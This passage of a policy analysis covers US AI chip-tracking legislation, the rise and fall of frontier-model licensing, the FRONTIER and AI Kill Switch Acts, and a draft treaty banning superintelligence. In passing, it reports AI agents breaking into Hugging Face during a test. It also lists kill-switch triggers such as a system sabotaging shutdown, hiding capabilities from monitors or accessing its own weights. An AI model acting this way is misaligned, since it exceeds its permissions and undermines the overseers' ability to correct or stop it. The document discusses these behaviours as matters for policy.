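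The claim that tracking is infeasible has held up less well. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster was promoting the bill, and Nvidia did not put the statement in writing or respond to reporters who asked it to confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, had concluded that signal checks would be the cheapest of the permitted methods.

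Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department's export bureau could audit the identity and location of their chips (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* calls these companies "neoclouds"). Nvidia is unlikely to impose the tool on its customers if it thinks the technology cannot work.

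This is still an easy test, because the customers want to stay on good terms with their supplier. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about the size of Tencent's single lease. It also reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply.

Opponents also warn about lost sales. Industry executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman writing in Townhall, compares the bill and two related bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules.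 Tiahrt notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

The comparison fits the other two bills better. One would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Chip Security Act would add a condition to sales that remain legal, and an honest buyer could meet it at little cost. Some governments may still prefer chips that do not report to an American server.

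### The defense bill

All three bills were in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them. The scandal that strengthened support for the bills began when newspapers linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia that was under investigation for smuggling. Huang said he had never believed she was a spy.

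According to one congressman's account in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, he testified behind closed doors on 1 December and accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The Republican speaker of the House and his Democratic counterpart supported putting chip restrictions in the final text.

Chip tracking had sponsors and a legislative vehicle, but on 3 December Congress was still considering the measures. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, who put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%. That is an advocate's guess, and it does not specify which measures would pass. A year earlier, another chip bill with wide support, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the final defense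 bill.

### Has the charge of unenforceability been answered?

The problem of locating AI chips is largely solved for new chips that are online and held by commercial customers. The physics is simple, the cost is small compared with Nvidia's profits, and the main manufacturer has itself begun to demand location checks. Older chips, chips in transit and chips held by a capable government remain difficult to locate.

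Punishment is also possible, but it is slower than detection. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. This hurts an intermediary that needs more American chips, but it does not recover the chips already in China. The export bureau is also short of staff and modern equipment, so it could take a long time to investigate an alarm from a landmark server. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

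The charge still holds for monitoring how chips are used. Avellar and Grunewald set out to list methods that could be working within about a year, and none of those methods examines what a chip computes. The closest are auditing how much compute a customer received and comparing the customer's stated purpose with its business. Shavit's scheme would properly establish what a chip computes, but it depends on a transcript check that nobody had made secure when he proposed it. Legislators who left on-chip monitoring out of their bills in 2025 and 2026 therefore had a sound reason, whether or not they stated it.

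The return of location checks is weak evidence that the field had neglected them. Only two years passed between Shavit's paper and the Chip Security Act, and by then smuggling had become a concern for both parties, so the idea gained sponsors with no particular interest in AI safety. In 2023, the same bill, justified by the risks of large training runs, probably would not have made it into the defense bill.

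### What export control leaves of the original purpose

The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or move around abroad, but not those in data centres in the United States, where American frontier developers do much of their training. Even if the Commerce Department enforced the Act perfectly, it would learn that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China but not that a developer had carried out a forbidden training run in Texas. Shavit wanted governments to be able to oversee their own companies as well as foreign ones.

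The Act would be more useful for international agreements. Avellar and Grunewald see export control as a chance to test methods that a future agreement on AI could adopt, and the chip keys, landmark servers and trained inspectors could all be reused. But under the Act, American officials would watch other countries' chips to keep them from China, so China would have little reason to trust the results. Shavit instead wanted an international group to run the directory, and chipmakers to use openly published security designs so that rivals could check them for hidden weaknesses. If restrictions also speed up the switch to Huawei, as Tiahrt fears, an American register will cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

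Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before going online. This would revive the switch-off he wanted in 2025. A government could attach conditions to the licences, including limits on what the chips may train, but its inspectors would need a way to check how the chips are used, which they still lack.

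## Licensing frontier AI and giving government the power to halt it

Foster's planned bill would license chips. In 2023 the better-known idea in Washington was to license the AI models themselves. A developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model, much as a drug company needs permission to sell a new drug. Congress never voted on such a law, and by 2025 the idea had almost no sponsors left. In 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed letting the government order a company to slow or stop a model that is already running, which would not require a licensing system.

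### How a licence would work

A licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare plans for licensing AI with the licences that governments already require for vaccines, guns, exports and nuclear reactors. A regime for AI models would have five parts:

1. The law sets a threshold for the models that need a licence, based for instance on training compute, cost or measured abilities.
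2. The developer applies, describing the model, its training data and its plans for managing the risks.
3. Officials or approved outsiders run tests. Before training there is no model to examine, so they can judge only the developer's plans and security. Before release they can test the model itself.
4. The agency attaches conditions, such as reporting accidents, guarding the model against theft and admitting auditors.
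5. The agency can revoke the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or a new danger appears.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere suggested requiring a licence for the wide release of any model that posed severe risks to public safety. They thought a second licence, for development, might also be necessary, because thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

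Other tools are less restrictive than licensing. Under a disclosure rule, a company publishes information about its model. Under a registration rule, it files the information with an agency, which records it but doesn't decide whether the model may go ahead. Under an audit rule, someone else checks the company's claims. An emergency power lets officials step in when something goes wrong but otherwise leaves companies free to train and release models. These categories overlap in practice. Guha and colleagues point out that a compulsory audit is effectively a licence if the government must review it before the model is released.

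### How licensing gained and lost its sponsors

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, told the same hearing that he favoured "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". He and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to license technology platforms above a certain size in users and sales. That was a poor threshold for AI because it would not have covered OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside the field knew the company.

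Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something closer to Altman's request. Under their framework, an independent body would license companies to deploy advanced general-purpose models if they tested the models first, reported incidents and accepted audits. The framework was an outline, but the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill supplied legal text. The bill would require permits for the riskiest systems and give officials emergency powers to stop dangerous AI work. Congressional staff asked which department would enforce it.

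In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models before release, but only for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Romney retired the following month, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Licensing then dropped off the federal agenda. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal moved on to a bill for a federal evaluation programme, which other legislators treated as a way of sending a message. The White House resisted even much lighter rules. In February 2026 it called a Republican's bill in Utah "unfixable", although the bill mainly required safety plans and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called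 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary vetting of advanced models and, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

Licensing lost its sponsors one by one, so there is no veto message or committee report explaining why. But its critics published their objections while it still had powerful supporters. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, published a short version of Guha and colleagues' critique in November 2023, six months after Altman's testimony.

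### The case that licensing was premature

Guha and colleagues asked whether the technology exists to implement each of four tools and whether a government agency could run it. They also looked for ways each tool might work against other public goals. They did not consider whether Congress would pass them.

| Tool | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
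| Disclosure | Some of the required information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to decide what matters and to verify it | It may change nothing, or burden some companies much more than others |
| Registration | The entry criteria may not match the risk | Too many filings, evasion, and overlap between agencies | It may discourage the outside researchers who find flaws |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to write for a model with no fixed use | The agency has to approve, supervise and revoke | It may protect established companies from competition |
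| Auditing | Auditors lack agreed criteria | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit | It is effective but expensive |

Even lighter tools need enforcement. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone, although the law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day. A register of AI models could fail the same way.

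Licensing has further problems because the agency must either approve or refuse a model. Regulators can design a crash test because they know how people use cars. A general-purpose model may write poems, diagnose diseases or search for software flaws, and its developer does not know all its uses when applying for a licence. Developers also update their models often, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to approve a range of future changes to medical AI in advance, but those products have a known purpose.

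Weak tests are especially harmful when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 models submitted are too dangerous to release, and that the agency's test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, the agency will block 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about 86% of the models it blocks will be safe. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody could have supplied real ones in 2023. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises the opposite worry, that an approved model may still be unsafe. If developers cannot predict or remove failures in models they have full access to, an official certificate may only create false confidence.

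Romney's bill partly avoided this difficulty by limiting the review to four kinds of danger. Testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is easier than testing whether it is safe in general. But a regulator would still have needed a threshold for how much help was too much, and specialists had not agreed on one.

The shortage of staff was just as serious. The FDA shows that a government can learn to license AI, since it had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. But it approved the first in 1995, so it had nearly thirty years to gain experience with much narrower products. Its drug reviews suggest that licensing could be too slow for frontier AI. The median review took 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, and a standard application still took about ten months in 2018, longer than most AI models stay at the frontier. Guha and colleagues counted at least eight agencies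 with some authority over AI, and advised against putting a new one above them.

Compute thresholds are a third weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 will be matched in 2026 by one that took 1.25 × 10²⁵. A fixed threshold would miss the later model, and lowering the threshold to catch it would cover more and more companies. Guha and colleagues feared that applications would overwhelm the agency, and noted that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosted over 120,000 of them.

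That fear now looks exaggerated if only frontier models need a licence. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a small agency could review each new one, though perhaps not every update.

The last objection is that licensing helps companies that are already large. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and such costs keep small firms out. When Altman asked for licences, economists quickly suspected him of seeking a similar advantage. The objection is fairly weak at the frontier, though, because a company that can spend more than $100 million on training can afford an application. It becomes strong if the threshold has to fall every year to keep up with better methods.

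The Constitution is a smaller obstacle than some opponents suggest. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. They pay as much attention to administrative law, which governs how an agency may use the authority Congress gives it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so he had no reason to exaggerate the legal difficulties.

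One part of the critique is less convincing now. Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, and showed that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those a chatbot had given students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recommended monitoring the laboratories that make pathogens instead. Whether or not that is good advice for biology, it has no equivalent for a model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. The case for overseeing models directly is therefore stronger than it was, but the tests and staff needed to do it are still missing.

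### What Winter and Bullock would build first

An agency that lacks tests and staff will still lack them a year later unless someone pays for them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that strict rules, such as licensing only systems already proven safe, would be premature. But they also think that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and learn to handle secret information. If it waits until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably regulate late and clumsily.

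They would therefore spend heavily now on the ability to regulate:

- Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters, such as test results and security measures, to the federal government.
- The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's S.B. 53 gives its special protection only to employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks.
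- Congress would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, on a legal footing with more money and a wider mandate. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding.
- The government would hire more experts than it needs at present, perhaps with a reserve corps from industry to call on in an emergency.
- Officials would write detailed voluntary standards for protecting AI laboratories against spies and thieves.

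Audits would come next, once reporting worked. Winter and Bullock would postpone rules on how companies must build their models. They would also wait to override state laws until Congress had settled on a federal approach.

Wherever a law has to define a frontier model, they would let an agency set and revise the definition. S.B. 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the California legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a legislature would have needed a new bill to respond to the release.

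Winter and Bullock are less convincing on priorities. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would repay the money many times over. This would justify nearly any programme that does no harm. They also assume that money is the constraint, but testing, auditing and security may all need the same few hundred specialists at once.

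Winter and Bullock answer people who wanted the government to do nothing, but they do not show that licensing was ready in 2023. They largely agree on the next steps with Guha and colleagues, who also recommended incident reporting and outside audits. Some supporters of licensing might still reply that an agency learns to license only by doing it, as the FDA did. As a compromise, Guha and colleagues suggest supervised trials in which companies and regulators try out new products before a licence becomes compulsory.

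By either standard, the government made a mistake in 2025 when it dropped a reporting rule that would have required little work. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, but that is a reason to pass a statute requiring the reports rather than to drop them. The department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

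Critics may worry that an agency with new abilities will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting, hiring and testing are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise them. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because of the risk of abuse, though they concede that officials might need them in a real emergency. In their view, the government had already misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation with the Department of War.

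### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, three months after Winter and Bullock's essay, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Within days, House members from both parties introduced two bills centred on emergency powers, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

The FRONTIER Act came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of a draft they had published in June as the Great American AI Act, and it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that developers would undergo audits and assessments according to their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that carry out the assessments. The Act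 would therefore license inspectors instead of models, which is much easier because an agency can check an auditor's training and independence without knowing everything a model might do.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. A Los Angeles Times columnist called the bill the strongest federal AI regulation so far, and expected neither safety advocates nor large companies to be entirely happy with it (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

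State law has been the most contested issue. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what states have enacted. The June draft would have frozen state rules for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. A week later, she had not released the text of the new bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

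### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on the emergency power. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill covers a system if the computing power behind it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, its operator offers it to outside users, and the operator earns at least $500 million a year from it.

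According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would have to maintain controls that let it refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable a single ability or shut everything down. The secretary of homeland security could order the company to use these controls after a serious incident, but no official could operate them directly. Serious incidents would include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors or gaining access to its own weights, as well as unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

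The order would have to match the danger, so officials would normally start with something milder than a full shutdown. The company would have to keep its records and the model's weights, and inspectors could visit to check that it had obeyed. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack that inspired it. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack started during a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The researchers who proposed a licence for development in 2023 had worried about unreleased models like this one. The revenue requirement leaves a similar gap, because a new system from a new company has no revenue yet. The $100 million threshold will also become outdated, much as S.B. 1047's would have.

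A shutdown order can't stop every copy of a model either. It works for a model that runs on its owner's servers, but if the owner has published the weights or somebody has stolen them, other people can keep running the model after the owner shuts it down.

### Where the bills stood in December

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the bill passed before that Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

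President Trump might not veto a shutdown power. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that he had spoken in favour of kill switches but warned against burdensome regulation. In September he dismissed the claim that AI would take over the world as a "hoax".

In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. It is still unsettled which department should be in charge, since one bill relies on Commerce and the other on Homeland Security. Committees are competing too. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

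Few people advocate prior approval, even now. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a federal agency like those that regulate and license nuclear power and aviation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and forbid some systems. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts, and Lieu was drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure.

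### Why the power to halt came back without the licence

An imperfect test works better for emergency orders than for licensing. Suppose officials used the same test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, but only after a serious incident, when perhaps half of the models under suspicion are dangerous. Out of 100 such models, they would stop 40 dangerous ones and 5 safe ones. About 11% of their orders would be mistakes, compared with 86% of refusals under the licence. They would also have far fewer decisions to make.

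The government can use an emergency power only after somebody notices an incident, and by then the harm may already have happened. The power is therefore a poor substitute for a licence if the first serious failure could be irreversible. People who expect such a failure have a reason to want prior approval despite its many mistakes. Those who expect smaller warnings first can reasonably settle for the power to halt.

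Setting licensing aside in 2023 and 2024 looks like a sound choice of priorities. Critics gave specific reasons at the time, and most of these have held up. Congress also didn't take up the idea after a serious incident and an election had made it much more willing to regulate AI. This is some evidence that licensing wasn't overlooked, but it isn't decisive, because the president had publicly ruled licensing out and legislators may have avoided it for that reason alone.

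It is harder to judge whether the power to halt was overlooked or rightly set aside. S.B. 1047 and the Center for AI Policy's model bill both included a version of it, but each tied it to a long list of other duties, so a legislator who disliked the rest had little opportunity to consider it separately. Drafting a short federal bill in 2024 would have taken little effort. However, Lieu and Moran's bill came after an accident had changed conditions, so its revival of the idea is weak evidence that the idea was neglected earlier. Winter and Bullock's fear that the power would be abused is also a serious reason for not having pursued it.

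The preparatory work was much more clearly neglected. Critics of licensing and leading companies both supported incident reports, testing staff and secure channels, which would have been useful whichever law Congress eventually chose. Both 2026 bills depend on officials who can tell a dangerous system from a faulty one. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, but Winter and Bullock expect recruiting the experts and setting up secure testing to take years.

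## An international ban on superintelligence

Some people think that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, could kill everyone or take permanent control. Many of them want states to ban it everywhere, because a shutdown order from the American government would not bind a developer in China. Unlike the windfall clause, this proposal has a full legal text, and thousands of people have signed statements supporting it. But no government is known to have adopted it by the start of December 2026.

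### Pauses, caps, prohibitions and delays

A *pause* stops some kinds of work for a set time or until a condition is met. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

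A *compute cap* forbids training runs above a certain size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft treaty, which borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

A *prohibition defined by capabilities* bans AI systems that can do certain things, regardless of how they were trained. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. More than 800 prominent people had signed the statement when it appeared, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

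A *managed delay* lets development continue slowly under supervision. In "Plan A", a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the meantime, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group, which includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it.

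### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They combine a prohibition with a compute cap, and expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test for that safely, so they add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build one.

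The limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² need no permission.
- Models that existed before the treaty may receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

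The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's heaviest duties begin and a hundredth of California's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal to train. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit. People could keep using them, partly because the weights of many had been published and no treaty could recall them.

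Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster that size could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit, even using low-precision arithmetic at half its top speed. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving monitored chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

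The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the compute they are allowed. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, ways of training across many small sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish a line of research that the treaty's technical body prohibits outright. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

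The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and could veto the technical body's decisions. Any member country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year, and would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

But every such inspection needs the council's unanimous consent, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this, but an accuser would have much less evidence to show other governments from spying than from an inspection.

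Each country would set its own penalties for people and companies, severe enough to deter them. If a country broke the rules, the council could monitor it more closely, make it surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against another country, even one that never joined. These could include sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre.

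### Defining what the ban covers

A capability-based ban seems to need a definition that a court could apply, and its advocates have proposed several very different ones. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of an American bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This nearly matches the usual definition of artificial general intelligence, which several companies openly aim to build. The bill would therefore forbid far more than its title suggests.

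ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* instead refers to systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. A prosecutor could argue that the agents that broke into Hugging Face already met some of these conditions.

The treaty draft mostly avoids the problem, because inspectors would enforce limits on compute and would not have to decide whether a system was superintelligent. Speed limits work the same way, since police don't have to prove that a speeding driver was dangerous. However, the treaty would forbid some harmless training and permit any dangerous training that needed little compute. The objection is strong against a ban that relies on a description of capabilities, but much weaker against one that adds measurable limits.

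### China and other holdouts

Critics also say that a country that stopped would lose its lead to another. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

The proposal would include both countries from the start and put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to nonmembers. This could pressure most outsiders to join, because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. It would put less pressure on China, which is building its own supply chain.

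The leading companies have a similar problem. According to Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei have both supported slowing down if others do too. A treaty is meant to meet that condition. The Sanders–Casar bill would not meet it at first, because it would pause advanced development in the United States while American diplomats were still seeking agreements abroad.

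### What inspectors could catch

Larger data centres are harder to hide. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection with the power use given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. The training times assume that the chips run at half their top speed and use low-precision arithmetic.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | Finding the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
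|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably feasible | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A country secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a few months would need a site large enough for foreign intelligence services to find. But a few hundred hidden chips could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in weeks, and might well go unnoticed. A ban on frontier-scale training would therefore be much easier to verify than a ban on all training above the treaty's limit.

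Even large data centres can be hidden. A government could power one off the public grid with reactors like those on an aircraft carrier, which can generate up to a few hundred megawatts. Satellite images may show underground construction but not its purpose. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, and around 500 data centres worldwide already used more than 10 megawatts in 2023.

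The people working on a secret project could also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could expose a project even if it were split among many small sites. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 200 participants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten, it is under 10%. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, but a small team would still be less likely to expose the project than a large one.

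Forbidden research is the hardest breach to detect, because a handful of people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers would leave hardly any trace. Larger efforts would be easier to notice. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if they disappeared from public work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, grouped by whether they target secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of technology. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, which doesn't establish how often any of them would succeed.

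Inside declared facilities, inspectors would struggle to tell what a chip is computing. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but still let finished models run, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links. But running models may also have become a problem. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of substantially advancing AI research, but a year later Amodei warned that AI systems were increasingly building their successors. If running models can substantially advance AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people were doing with finished models, which Scher and colleagues feared might become impossible.

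No inspection could stop a country from breaking the treaty openly. It could only give the others time to respond.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Like a licensing threshold, the treaty's cap would weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. After *n* years, matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would require

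10²⁴ / 3^*n*

If research continued at that pace, the computation needed to match a model at today's upper limit would drop below 10²² after about 4.2 years, and a developer could then build such a model without having to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same line of research, the estimated saving from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

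The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for 30 days. But inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters, and clusters at the present limit are already hard to find. Scher and colleagues reluctantly restrict research for this reason, so their treaty depends on the rules that are hardest to verify.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make research public instead of stopping it. Governments could then see which methods were becoming dangerous, and researchers would have less reason to hide. Publication would also give any defector the latest methods, so Plan A needs tight control of hardware. Neither stopping research nor making it public works well if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence on a few ordinary computers.

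### Enforcement by force

The draft would allow one country to attack another's data centre on credible evidence that the other country was building superintelligence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. They argue that writing the rules down makes war less likely, because governments know in advance what will provoke an attack. The attacker would have to publish its aims and say what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

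Countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and a nuclear-armed one might well retaliate. Intelligence about a hidden data centre could also be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent. But by November 2026 Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) was describing a US–Israeli war against Iran, so the precedent gives little reassurance that such strikes stay limited.

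A treaty could leave out the clause on force and rely on sanctions, but governments could still attack. The main effect of leaving it out would be to remove its conditions on when and how they may do so. The danger of war is a good reason to want reliable inspections before relying on a ban, since a government that can check its suspicions has less reason to bomb on suspicion alone.

### What the world would give up

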